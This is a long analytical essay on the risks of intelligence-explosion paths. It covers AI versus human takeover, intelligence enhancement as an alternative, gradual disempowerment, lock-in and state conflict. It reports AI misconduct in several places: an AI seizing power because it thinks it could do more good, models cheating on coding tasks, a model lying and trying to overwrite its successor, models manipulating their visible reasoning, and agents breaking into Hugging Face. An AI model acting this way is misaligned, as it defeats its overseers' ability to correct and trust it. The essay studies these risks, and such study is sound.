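Even if someone is bound to build self-improving AI, a new company may bring the date forward. If Recursive makes it arrive a year earlier, everyone else loses a year of preparation, and Clune's team would have to make the technology much safer to compensate. Every other company can give the same reason for joining in, including the careless ones, since few people think of themselves as careless. If enough talented people work on the technology because they believe it is inevitable, their work may make it inevitable.

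Clune adds that the methods of self-improving AI can help with safety. He and his colleagues have built systems that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures, so that developers can fix the faults. If these tools improve as quickly as the models do, safety research could keep up with a fast explosion better than Ord expects. But developers can't tell how many faults the search has missed from the number it finds.

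Competition can make it rational to hurry even when everyone knows the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe would hurt all competitors equally. Suppose winning is worth 100 to each of two countries and losing is worth 20. Suppose also that, whoever wins, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Winning is then worth 70 on average and losing 14. If the chance of disaster rises to 60%, the figures fall to 40 and 8. Winning is worth five times as much as losing in both cases, so the size of the risk gives neither country a reason to stop.

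The danger is relevant to the decision only if someone's choice can change how large it is. If a careful developer's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one's has 30%, that is a good reason to want the careful developer to win. But racing leaves the careful developer less time to make its system safer. If haste raises its risk to 30% as well, safety is no longer a reason for it to join the race.

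Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 for keeping a lead in AI. In "From AGI to Superintelligence", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected companies to run automated researchers equivalent to perhaps 100 million human ones. Limited computing power would constrain them, but they could still make a decade's progress in algorithms in a year or less. He thought the resulting superintelligence would probably give its owner a decisive military advantage, so a small early lead could become overwhelming, as Ord also warns.

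Aschenbrenner thought early automated researchers might appear in 2026 or 2027, with full automation and a tenfold acceleration by 2028. That timetable still looks possible, since OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is also 2028.

Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear which developer was ahead and that any lead was only a few months. A leader can make the world safer by using its lead to pause and take extra precautions. Bostrom finds such a pause relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a developer three months ahead has only three months for those precautions, and if it never slows down for fear of losing its place, its lead adds nothing to safety.

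### Whether a human ruler would be worse

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) compares the two kinds of takeover once they have happened. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad, contrary to the usual assumption. Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers who described the three feedback loops, calls the piece a rough research note. He doesn't recommend the AI-driven path, and he considers AI takeover a serious risk.

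He starts with how far people fall short of their own moral standards. Evolution often favored selfishness and cruelty, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody notices. Society punishes some of this, but it can't read people's thoughts or watch them all the time.

By comparison, Davidson finds current AI models patient, honest and kind. During one stage of training, developers reward answers that seem helpful, harmless and honest. Developers can also watch a model much more closely than a parent can watch a child, and give it far more practice at being good. He admits that developers of superhuman systems may increasingly, by mistake, reward those systems for tricking people into thinking they did a good job.

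The models Davidson praised in January 2025 mostly answered questions, so however polite they were in conversation, they had little opportunity to seize anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the following year were less reassuring. In the discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader guessed that Anthropic's Claude was more cooperative than the median Western person in simulated games. But the models had no money to win or lose, so the games couldn't show how they would behave when something was at stake.

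Davidson himself also warns that much more of future models' training will probably consist of automatically scored tasks such as programming and AI research. This rewards productive habits, such as making progress every minute, using resources well and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. An AI with only these drives might fill the future with efficient activity that has almost no value to people. Davidson expects some training in kindness to remain, and thinks the resulting systems would still create a lot of value, though they might waste large parts of the future.

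He thinks AI systems that work as carers or teachers would get plenty of training in kindness, while those in research and development might get only a little. Research systems would be in charge on an AI-driven path, so his optimism about today's friendly assistants applies least to them. He suggests training them in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where developers would sometimes check their behaviour.

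### What a takeover reveals

The argument so far compares typical people with typical AI systems, but the people and systems that seize power may not be typical. Suppose that 95 of a hundred AI systems are kinder than almost anyone alive and the other five care about something bizarre. On average, the hundred systems might be better than a hundred people. But if only those five would ever take over, the kindness of the other 95 would make no difference to life under an AI ruler.

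Davidson accepts that uncertainty about AI values makes AI takeover look worse. People know roughly how much human values vary, but much less about what future AI systems will value, so the worst cases could be very bad. A takeover would also show that the developers' alignment methods had failed.

Davidson replies that a takeover might show only a partial failure. Developers try to give AI systems good values and to make them corrigible, meaning willing to accept correction and to leave people in control. A system could care about human welfare and still seize power because it thought it could do more good that way. Davidson therefore treats a takeover as strong evidence that developers failed to make the system corrigible, but only moderate evidence that they failed to give it good values. He also doubts that an AI would care about something wholly alien, because he thinks people and AI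 systems learn much the same concepts.

Human rulers would not be typical people either. Davidson expects that someone who seized the world would probably be self-obsessed, manipulative and lacking in empathy. Such a person might be cruel for pleasure or revenge, motives that an AI with strange aims would not have. A human ruler would also be more likely than an AI to make enormous mistakes, but could avoid many of them by taking an AI's advice. However, a ruler with complete security and unlimited wealth would have less reason to mistreat anyone.

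Several readers in the LessWrong discussion were not persuaded. One pointed out that AI systems often learn goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. For example, researchers tried to teach a system to identify tumours, and it learned to identify rulers instead. Researchers can usually work out what went wrong in a simple system, but a more complex system's mistaken goals might make no sense to people. Another reader argued that if alignment turns out to be hard, AI systems will be more likely to take over and will also have worse values when they do. Davidson's separation of good values from corrigibility would then be less reassuring.

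The risk of extinction is another reason to fear an AI takeover more than a human one. Hardly anyone wants the human race to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants something from other people, whether love, admiration or terror. As long as people survive, their descendants may overthrow the regime or outlast it. One objection is that past conquerors needed other people's cooperation, so we can learn little from history about a ruler who doesn't. Such a ruler might prefer AI companions and get rid of nearly everyone else. This is possible, but an AI with unknown aims seems more likely to have no use for people from the start.

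One participant recalled that various forum members had considered the question and judged human takeover probably better in expectation. After reading Davidson's arguments, that participant still thought so, though with significant uncertainty. All these opinions, including Davidson's, are informal. The replies seem stronger on the worst outcomes, because nobody knows how strange an AI's aims could be, but Davidson has the better case on cruelty.

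Even if he is right about which ruler would be worse, the choice between the two paths also depends on how likely each takeover is. Suppose, for illustration, that the AI-driven path had a 20% chance of AI takeover and a 2% chance of human takeover, while the human-controlled path had a 5% chance of AI takeover and a 10% chance of human takeover. Human takeover would then have to be almost twice as bad as AI takeover for the AI-driven path to be the better choice.

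## The case for making people smarter first

In both paths that Davidson compares, somebody builds very capable AI soon. Some people would rather delay that and enhance humans first. Enhanced people would do better science, including the science of making people smarter, and might eventually work out how to build safe AI. Human biology changes far too slowly for an intelligence explosion, so the proposal is an alternative to both paths, or a stage before either.

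### A loop that runs through people

Pearce (2012) presents an ambitious version of this case in *The Biointelligence Explosion*. Choosing and editing embryos would improve people only once per generation, so he thinks it would take hundreds or perhaps thousands of years to produce superintelligence. Adults who rewrote their own genes could make repeated improvements much faster. They would use narrow AI (systems built for one kind of task) to simulate possible changes, then use their improved minds to design the next ones.

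Pearce's own example suggests how messy this could get. Researchers gave mice extra copies of a gene that helps with learning, but the cleverer mice also seemed to feel more pain. A person who copied the experiment might add another change to dull the pain, and would then have to deal with that change's side effects. Proper trials would take decades, and Pearce expects ethics committees to reject most of them, so he imagines people experimenting on themselves without permission. Humans would be making all the improvements, but nobody could stop the process or follow what was happening.

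*The biological intelligence explosion*, a post on LessWrong, describes a tamer loop in which genetic engineers treat themselves, think more clearly and discover further treatments. It predicts that the limits of the human body would end the process long before AI would reach its own limits. The post suggests that a brain could use ten times as much energy, because food is cheap. A reader replied that this brain would need about twice as much blood as the heart normally pumps to the whole body. Another thought that slightly enhanced people would soon find it easier to build an AI than to enhance themselves further.

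### What exists, and how much it might add

Embryo selection is the method closest to ordinary use. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) often produces several embryos for one couple. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants, and the parents can choose the embryo with the best score. According to *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk* (2024), IVF patients in some countries can already buy such screening. *Foretelling the Future* (2025) still calls it experimental, because most of the evidence comes from models rather than from children.

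For IQ, the expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring embryo is roughly

gain = 15 × *m* × √(*V* ÷ 2).

The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. *V* is the share of that variation that the polygenic score can predict from people's own genes. The formula halves it because siblings have only half as much genetic variation among them as the whole population. Finally, *m* is how far the best embryo typically stands above the average one, in standard deviations. It is about 1.5 for ten embryos and 2.5 for a hundred. The formula gives these gains in IQ points:

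| Variation that the score predicts (*V*) | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4.9%** | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| **14%** | 5 | 6 | 10 |
| **33%** | 7 | 9 | 15 |

*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* reports that the genetic scores available when it appeared explained 4.9% of the variation in intelligence, and that scores of this type could explain at most 14%. Its simulation of selecting among ten embryos produces a gain of 6 IQ points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* uses a figure of 33% and calculates a gain of 9 points. Lencz and colleagues (2021), in *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy*, put the gain at only about 2.5 points. Even ten healthy embryos is optimistic for most couples. When one person takes two IQ tests a month apart, the results differ by 8 points on average.

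Polygenic scores are improving. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'* (2025) used scores that could predict 12% of the variation in general ability at age 25, although some of that may reflect the families people grew up in. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) tested a newer score on siblings, which removes most of this problem, and its results would imply a gain of about 7 points from choosing among ten embryos. A company built that score as a commercial product and hasn't disclosed exactly how, so outsiders can't verify the figure.

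Gains of this size would matter across a whole population but wouldn't produce a generation of geniuses. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* (2014), Shulman and Bostrom expected embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years.

Larger gains would need repeated selection in the laboratory. Scientists would choose the embryos with the best genetic scores, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without waiting for each generation to grow up. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *iterated embryo selection* says this could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations, and three standard deviations of IQ is 45 points. The main obstacle is making the eggs and sperm, which researchers have managed in mice but not in people. Genetic scores based on ordinary people might also stop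 predicting a trait far outside its normal range.

Gene editing would change an embryo's variants directly instead of waiting for a lucky combination. According to *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* (2019), it is possible in theory to give someone a high genetic predisposition to intelligence using variants that other people already have, but going beyond the existing human range is much less feasible. Nobody can yet reliably edit hundreds of places in an embryo.

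Brain implants might help people who are already adults. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved from AI alignment to human enhancement, doesn't expect them to be quicker than genetic methods. His *FAQ* (2026) explains that billions of living people already provide evidence about which genes affect intelligence, but an experiment on an adult's brain might provide one data point after a year. Each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes could also take several years of research. Nobody has a sound estimate of how many IQ points an implant would add.

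He thinks brain emulation, running a detailed copy of someone's brain on a computer, would work but would take longer than genetic enhancement and be very dangerous. Anyone with the file could copy the emulated person and run the copies at high speed, which would give emulation many of the same problems as AI.

### Recognising a wrong answer

Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think alignment is solvable, but not by people as they are now. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, they compare today's researchers to alchemists. An alchemist could feel as sure that he could turn lead into gold as a physicist who knew how. In most sciences, people find out they were wrong and try again. Yudkowsky and Soares believe a mistake with superintelligence would kill everyone, so researchers would have to know beforehand that their solution worked.

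They cite Einstein as someone who needed very little correction from experiments. He worked out general relativity decades before anyone could check it against clocks on satellites. People one or two steps beyond Einstein might notice when they were rationalising or looking only for evidence that suited them. They would still make plenty of mistakes but would no longer be systematically overconfident.

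There is little evidence for this. Einstein also spent his last three decades on a unified theory of physics that never worked, so even he couldn't always tell a promising idea from a dead end. Recognising one's own errors may be partly a separate skill from intelligence, and embryo selection would favour whatever IQ tests measure. Benson-Tilsen accepts that wisdom, sanity and creativity are probably harder to enhance than intelligence. He hopes that if enough people become much more intelligent, some will also happen to have those qualities.

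Many AI researchers would rather have AI systems solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares object that a system clever enough to do this would already be dangerous, and that people couldn't check its answer. They think enhanced people would be easier to trust because humans come "pre-aligned", with much the same social feelings however clever they are. The enhanced researchers would only have to understand how to design a superintelligence properly, not become superintelligent themselves.

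*HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) argues more generally that greater human intelligence would probably reduce the danger from AI. Hardly anyone believes that making people less intelligent would reduce it, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were the safest. Benson-Tilsen admits this isn't a proof. He adds that doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm, as surgery takes more knowledge than wounding someone with a knife. And if millions of brilliant people were already curing diseases, fewer people would see a reason to take risks with AI.

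### Improving humanity or creating something new

Yudkowsky and Soares want to make people smarter so that someone can eventually build superintelligence safely. In *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*, Hänni wants humanity to keep improving itself for at least another century instead of building AI smarter than people.

Hänni argues that improving a mind is a different kind of act from creating one. If you had to become more intelligent, you could take a course in linear algebra or have gene therapy that changes a single variant, and you would still be there afterwards. You could also train an entirely new mind and let it replace you, but then you would be gone, even if the new mind were cleverer. Hänni thinks the same is true of humanity, which would continue if it used education and biology to become smarter but would hand the world over to something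 else if it used AI.

The argument also applies to values. If small changes to a mind make only small changes to what it cares about, slightly modified people who grow up in slightly modified societies should keep roughly human values. But small changes add up, and most past societies would have disliked many of today's values. Hänni replies that values ought to develop through people's own reflection. That is reasonable as long as reflection drives the changes in values, but genes and competition could change values too.

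Hänni puts a very high value on continuity. It would be very bad if enhanced people formed their own state and killed everyone else, but Hänni thinks it important that the future would still be human even then.

A stronger argument is that ordinary people would keep more of their place in the world. Raising a genius is expensive, and each genius can do only one job at a time, whereas a company can copy a capable AI system cheaply. So someone with an IQ of 100 would probably remain employable for a long time. Enhanced people would also need the same food, air and living space as everyone else, and many of the laws that protected them would protect unenhanced people too.

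### Time, access and authority

A human generation takes about twenty years. If training a frontier AI model takes three months, developers could produce 80 generations of AI before the first enhanced children were old enough to do research. Repeated selection would shorten the time between rounds, but the resulting child would still have to grow up. Society could therefore see how the first enhanced people turned out before going much further, though it might also need twenty years to discover a mistake.

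The benefits could go first to the rich. In the discussion of Hänni's note, one participant worried about a permanent division between a very smart group and everyone else. Another thought strong genetic enhancement could eventually cost between $5,000 and $25,000, not much more than IVF costs now, and suggested public vouchers. This participant expected parents to use the technology to different degrees, producing a broad range of people instead of two classes. The price is a guess about technology that doesn't exist, but the slow spread of enhancement would at least give governments time to notice growing inequality.

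One state could also try to keep the technology to itself. Pearce considers state enhancement programmes possible. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen worries that other countries might respond by developing AI more urgently to avoid falling behind. AI would be the obvious way to catch up, since building a new system takes much less time than raising a child to adulthood.

Within a country, parents would decide whether to use enhancement, doctors would provide it and legislatures would set the limits. Munday and Savulescu (2021), in *Three models for the regulation of polygenic scores in reproduction*, list the UK, France, Italy, Switzerland and Australia among the countries that allow embryo selection only to avoid disease. These countries would have to change the law to let parents choose an embryo for intelligence. Elsewhere there may be little regulation. Live Science (2026) reports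 that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a polygenic score must be before companies use it to select embryos, and that companies face little pressure to be open about the science.

People may first accept the technology for reasons other than raising intelligence. *Public Attitudes, Interests, and Concerns Regarding Polygenic Embryo Screening* (2024) reports that 81% of respondents in an American survey approved of screening embryos for cancer risk. Benson-Tilsen notes that selecting for health requires almost the same technology as selecting for intelligence.

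With so many people making the decisions, no company could direct the process as an AI company directs its research. That makes it harder for anyone to concentrate power, but it also means nobody could make sure the children grew up to work on alignment rather than in finance or AI development.

### Whether enhanced people would be harder to align

Hänni's note is a reply to the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks that aligning enhanced people would be harder than aligning AI. Developers choose what an AI system learns from. They can read much of its reasoning, pause it, go back to an earlier version and test a thousand identical copies. Parents can do none of this, and a gifted child soon learns to tell adults what they want to hear. An experiment to find out which genes make people kind would take twenty years and be hard to justify. Each enhanced person would also be different, so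 success with one would guarantee little about the next.

Millidge adds that people already have the faults that researchers fear in AI. They are often selfish, some are skilled at deception, and power tends to make them worse. He imagines society spending a trillion dollars a year on enhancement, about as much as it spends on data centres. At $100,000 a person, this would produce ten million extraordinarily intelligent people a year, and everyone else would soon depend on them. If a tenth of them turned out to be plotting to take over, the authorities would have a million suspects each year and no acceptable way to retrain them.

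He concludes that if developers can't align AI with all their advantages, nobody has much hope of aligning enhanced people. But those advantages help only if the methods work. Pachocki has warned that advanced systems could manipulate what they reveal of their reasoning, and restoring an earlier version helps only if someone notices the problem in time. People also have limits that make them less dangerous. A malicious genius can't make a million copies of himself overnight, and would live among other geniuses with good reason to stop him. One participant in the LessWrong discussion therefore thought it acceptable if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, though 10% seemed a bit high.

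The two sides also imagine different numbers of people. Millidge describes a new population that takes over most of society's thinking. Yudkowsky and Soares want a group of researchers who are visibly altruistic from the start, become smarter only slowly and work in a well-designed institution. They admit that people could reasonably fear a power grab even then. Still, Millidge's argument is much stronger against tens of millions of people with IQs of 300 than against a few thousand unusually gifted scientists.

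### Whether AI will arrive first

Millidge expects the genetic technology to take 15 to 30 years to be ready for large-scale use. The first children would need another 20 years to grow up, and then some years to solve anything, so he estimates that the whole process would take at least 40 to 50 years. OpenAI, by contrast, hopes to have an automated AI researcher in 2028.

Benson-Tilsen agrees that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AI that can take over the world arrives within 15 years, but he doubts that anyone can be confident it will. He thinks AI systems get most of their abilities by copying what people have already worked out, and may still lack the ability to form important new ideas. He also expects AI to do little for the most important research, because writing code isn't what limits that research. The rapid growth in Claude's share of Anthropic's research makes that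 expectation less reliable.

He calculates that enhancement would be worth hastening even so. Suppose that there is a 5% chance each year that dangerous AI arrives, and that enhanced people will remove the danger in 50 years' time. Speeding up their arrival by ten years would save the world if AI would otherwise have come in the last of those five decades. The chance of that is

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

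If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the benefit falls to about 1%. Either figure would be a remarkable benefit from a small field of research. But under the same assumptions, there is an 87% chance that AI arrives within 40 years and enhancement comes too late, or 99% in the faster case.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enhanced people couldn't win a race against AI companies, so their plan begins with a halt to AI development. A halt would answer the objection if it lasted long enough. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would end before the first enhanced child started school. On Millidge's estimate, the halt would have to last about half a century, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the enhanced researchers to have years or decades to work on alignment. Enhancing adults might shorten the wait, but Benson-Tilsen expects that to take decades too unless somebody funds a programme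 on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

So long a delay would do great harm by Bostrom's reckoning. At 62 million deaths a year, about 2.5 billion people would die in 40 years, although better medicine could save some of them. None of the best waiting times in his table is longer than 15 years. Anyone who expects researchers to solve alignment within a few years should prefer to build safe AI first and enhance people afterwards, when AI could help. Waiting for enhanced people makes more sense to someone who thinks today's researchers would fail even if they had decades, and who counts future generations as well as people alive today.

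Benson-Tilsen argues that a halt needs a plan like this, because otherwise it would only postpone the danger. But he also sees that enhancement could undermine the halt. Regulators can find large data centres, but theoretical AI research is harder to detect because it needs little more than ordinary computers and conversation. This research also depends on difficult ideas, so extra intelligence would speed it up more than it would speed up the work of persuading voters and passing laws. Governments might maintain a halt for forty years and then find it much harder to enforce, because the enhanced people they had been waiting for could work out how to build AI without a data centre.

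## The case that both paths could end badly

Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt because they expect both kinds of intelligence explosion to end in disaster. Others distrust both paths for reasons that have little to do with AI systems failing to follow instructions. Even if every system did what its owner wanted, people could gradually lose their influence, make an irreversible mistake, or go to war with one another, and a slow explosion wouldn't rule out any of these.

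### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. They start from the claim that these institutions serve people as well as they do partly because they need people to function.

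Most people in the economy can sell their labour. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the paper, told 80,000 Hours that this gives them security, because someone who loses everything can usually start again by finding work. He accepts economists' argument that there is always more work to do, so in principle people could always find a job at some wage. But employing someone takes trouble as well as money, and companies wouldn't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. Suppose a person does $5 of useful work an hour, but the AI systems around him lose $8 of work an hour waiting for him and correcting his mistakes. Even if he worked for nothing, a company would lose $3 an hour by employing him, so no company would want him.

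Culture has also had to keep people alive and productive, because groups with ruinous customs tended to shrink or lose out to their neighbours. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a Christian sect that, as he describes it, rejected violence and sex and no longer exists. AI systems would weaken this check because they could produce most of the stories and arguments people hear, and pass ideas to one another with no person involved. An idea could then spread widely even if it harmed people.

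Governments need people to pay taxes, fight and staff their offices. Duvenaud thinks Western governments have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and because freedom and private property were best for growth. Even the North Korean government has to feed its farmers and soldiers. A state funded by taxes from AI companies and defended by an automated army would have much less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Duvenaud would be more afraid of a human government in that position than of a machine government that still needed people.

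Each of these losses makes the others more likely. People without wages have less money to support a newspaper or a political party. A government that doesn't depend on them has little reason to help them by taxing AI companies. And if AI-made culture persuades people that machines make better decisions, they may not object. In the online discussion *Also very rough response*, one of the paper's authors is most worried that people will come to believe they should hand over as much power as possible, as quickly as possible.

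This result can occur without anyone wanting it. A hospital that lets a person operate when a machine would be safer looks reckless, and a company that waits for human approval loses business to one that doesn't. The result can occur even if every AI system always obeys its owner, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that methods for aligning individual systems aren't enough.

Keeping a person in the team might not help either. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, predicts that workers will face competition from people with AI assistants before they face it from AI systems working alone. If the assistants distort the values in a team's work but also make the team more efficient, it could still outcompete others. The collaboration that Weston and Foerster recommend would therefore have to protect people's judgement as well as their jobs.

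Depending on machines doesn't have to end in permanent disempowerment. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), that requires people to lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of getting it back. They could still be numerous and rich, and keep their formal authority. For example, a parliament might go on voting on the budget every year long after its members had lost the ability to change it.

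In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz points out that gradual disempowerment isn't necessarily slow, and that the whole process might take only a few years. He calls it the "Phase 2" problem because people would face it after surviving Phase 1 by solving alignment and preventing catastrophic misuse.

### Who would own the machines

Duvenaud argues that people might own the AI systems and still miss out on the profits if they neither did the work nor understood it. He compares them to England's landed aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and mostly knew the entrepreneurs. The aristocrats could see a new source of wealth appearing but had little part in it, and as far as he knows they ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer.

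The comparison supports only part of his argument. Aristocrats lost their dominance without dying out, and the people who displaced them needed the same food and air. Duvenaud also mentions kings who became figureheads, but their history looks more like a takeover than a gradual loss. One participant in the online discussion objects that the change took a lot of bloodshed. Charles I and Louis XVI were both executed, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers peacefully because they knew what could happen if they refused.

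Davidson makes the most detailed criticism in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, another set of rough notes. He agrees that people may stop earning wages. But if AI systems don't earn wages either, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, which leaves them nothing to save. Governments could also tax the AI systems' income at more than 50%. And people with money would still influence culture through what they choose to buy.

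Davidson finds it even harder to see how the heads of the leading governments and AI companies could lose their power. There are only a few dozen of them, they would have truthful AI advisers if developers had solved alignment, and they would have strong reason to protect themselves. He therefore expects a small number of people to end up with most of the power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

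Kulveit answers that property is only worth having while a state protects it, so people who live on investments or benefits depend heavily on the state. His co-author adds that a worker who loses his savings can still earn a living, but a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Kulveit also doubts that formal power will continue to bring real influence. Medieval kings had a large say in taxes and spending. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but the present King has almost no say in either.

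He sees a similar problem with AI systems in government. If they serve the state as an institution, ministers may come to approve whatever the systems recommend. If they serve the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship. Davidson asks why leaders wouldn't notice the first danger and change the systems' aims. Another of the paper's authors suggests that some leaders might knowingly accept a bargain that gave them wealth and power for a hundred years before AI took over.

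Davidson and Duvenaud also disagree about whether people could wait for signs of gradual disempowerment before acting. Davidson thinks it would be visible while there was still time to respond, and that AI could help people do so, whereas a sudden takeover might not be visible in time. Duvenaud is less confident, because people often see a problem coming and still can't stop it. For example, people who make clickbait know that it wastes their viewers' time, but they lose their audience if they make something better. Governments might also allow ordinary people to use only restricted AI systems that wouldn't help them organise an effective protest.

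Even people who kept their wealth could be in trouble later. An economy that doubled every year would be about a thousand times larger after ten years, and Duvenaud expects that land, energy or something else would eventually run short. A family living on an acre might then seem wasteful if the same resources could run millions of virtual beings. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that space has so many more resources than Earth that AI systems could easily leave people a share. Duvenaud compared people to monkeys living beside a growing city. A single government could protect their forest, but if the city grows piecemeal, somebody will always have a reason to take the next bit of land.

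*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. A shortage of chips or a popular revolt might stop the process while the economy still needed people.

Davidson's argument is better about the few people at the top, and the paper's is better about everybody else. For someone who runs neither a country nor an AI company, it may not matter much who is right. The human-controlled path offers such a person little protection, because it concerns how people build AI. They could carefully approve every new system without ever deciding together how many jobs or court cases to hand over to AI.

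### Slower work by the same methods

Yudkowsky and Soares think AI systems will escape human control no matter how slowly people build them. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that smooth progress wouldn't give researchers a second try with superintelligence. Methods that worked while AI was too weak to kill everyone would still have to work once it was strong enough to do so.

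Suppose researchers test an alignment method on fifty systems, each slightly stronger than the last, and all fifty behave well. The next system is the first that could defeat humanity. The earlier ones may have obeyed only because people could still stop them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how the new one will behave. Spending twice as long on the same fifty tests wouldn't change this.

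Engineers sometimes succeed without a full trial. Some space probes have worked the first time, even though nobody could bring them back for repairs. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that those engineers had strong theories to predict how their machines would behave, which AI researchers lack. Developers still train systems without understanding how they work inside, so a slower pace would give them the same kind of system a few years later.

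The usual reply is that intermediate systems will teach researchers what they need to know. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, disputes a reviewer's claim that people will have more than one chance if progress is continuous. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who has also worked at OpenAI, argues in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single "game over" threshold. If he is right, AI systems may become dangerous in some ways well before they are dangerous in others. A system that was good at hacking but couldn't run a power station might do serious damage that people could survive and study.

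A difference between two situations doesn't have to matter. A participant in the discussion of *A non-review* notes that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because a capable AI system, unlike such a machine, might well know its situation, including whether people could still switch it off.

People also have to act on what they learn. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that clear warnings are unlikely and that there have already been plenty of unclear ones, such as Claude models cheating on coding problems and an OpenAI model lying and trying to overwrite its successor. Developers kept building stronger systems. The break-in at Hugging Face had more effect, since it helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace, but it hasn't yet led to a method that anyone can trust with superintelligence.

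In an exchange about *The Problem*, a statement by Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, one commenter thought that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make an AI takeover look about three times less likely. If the risk would otherwise be 60%, it would fall to 20%. That is still far too high for most people to accept, so Yudkowsky and Soares could be right that a slow explosion isn't safe, but they would be wrong to conclude that its pace hardly matters.

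### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Successful alignment would let people carry out their decisions, including bad ones. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) reject the common view that everything depends on alignment. They expect an intelligence explosion to force people to make many important decisions that will be hard to reverse. When a regime, a set of values or some other state of affairs becomes very difficult to change, researchers call it lock-in.

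Values are the most familiar example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) considers what would have happened if people had trained AI systems in the 1960s. The systems would have learned moral attitudes that many people then accepted. If those systems had run the schools and courts and trained their own successors, civil rights campaigners would have had to overcome much more than other people's opinions. Voters eventually die and their children disagree with them, but an AI system can pass on an exact copy of its values to its successors.

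Duvenaud thinks this argument rests partly on an illusion. People measure moral progress by how close a society is to their own values, so the past looks worse the further back they go. By the same standard, the future would also look worse as its values moved away from theirs. He therefore wants to lock in human values at a general level, leaving out local or temporary details. Wiblin replied that if there are moral facts, people can discover them, as they do in science, and nobody would want to be stuck with the science of the year 1000. Duvenaud answered that AI successors wouldn't necessarily care about such facts, so people would still have to preserve whatever concern for morality they had. The two views are compatible if people lock in the ability to change their minds.

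Even if AI obeys people, they still have to decide what it should do, and they could also make a lasting mistake about digital minds, meaning AI systems that have experiences or interests of their own. If such systems can suffer and the law treats them as property, a company could make a million copies of one before any court heard its case. Giving every copy a vote would instead let whoever can afford the most copies win the election.

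Wiblin raised the possibility that someone who feared permanent mistreatment of AI systems might prefer that those systems took control. Duvenaud thought it would be a strange coincidence if giving up control led to the best moral outcome. AI systems competing with one another might create weaker systems and exploit them in turn.

Space is a third area where early decisions could last. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn of races to grab resources beyond Earth. If the first country to build a factory on an asteroid could keep everything it reached, and the factory could build more factories, a lead of a few months might decide who owned most of the solar system. They want governments to start working on rules for such claims now. They also think agreements to share power may be possible only before the explosion. Countries that don't know who will win have a reason to be generous to the loser, but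 that reason disappears once one is clearly ahead.

More time would help with all these decisions if people used it to argue, experiment and change course. But a small group could spend ten years writing a constitution for the solar system and still leave everyone else with one they hated and couldn't change.

### Several projects, each under control

Several human-controlled intelligence explosions could happen at once. Each country or company might have complete control of its own AI systems but none over its rivals'. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that competition between companies and between countries would make large-scale risks nearly inevitable even if AI remained under control. He doesn't expect a major power to do nothing while an adversary develops a potentially decisive advantage.

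A government might attack for defensive reasons. Suppose it believes there is a 40% chance that a rival's AI project will lead to permanent domination, and that bombing the rival's data centres would prevent this but have consequences a third as bad as domination. By those estimates, attacking is better than waiting, even if the rival has no hostile plans. A slower explosion would give the two governments longer to negotiate, but it would also lengthen the period in which the weaker one could see it was falling behind while it was still strong enough to attack.

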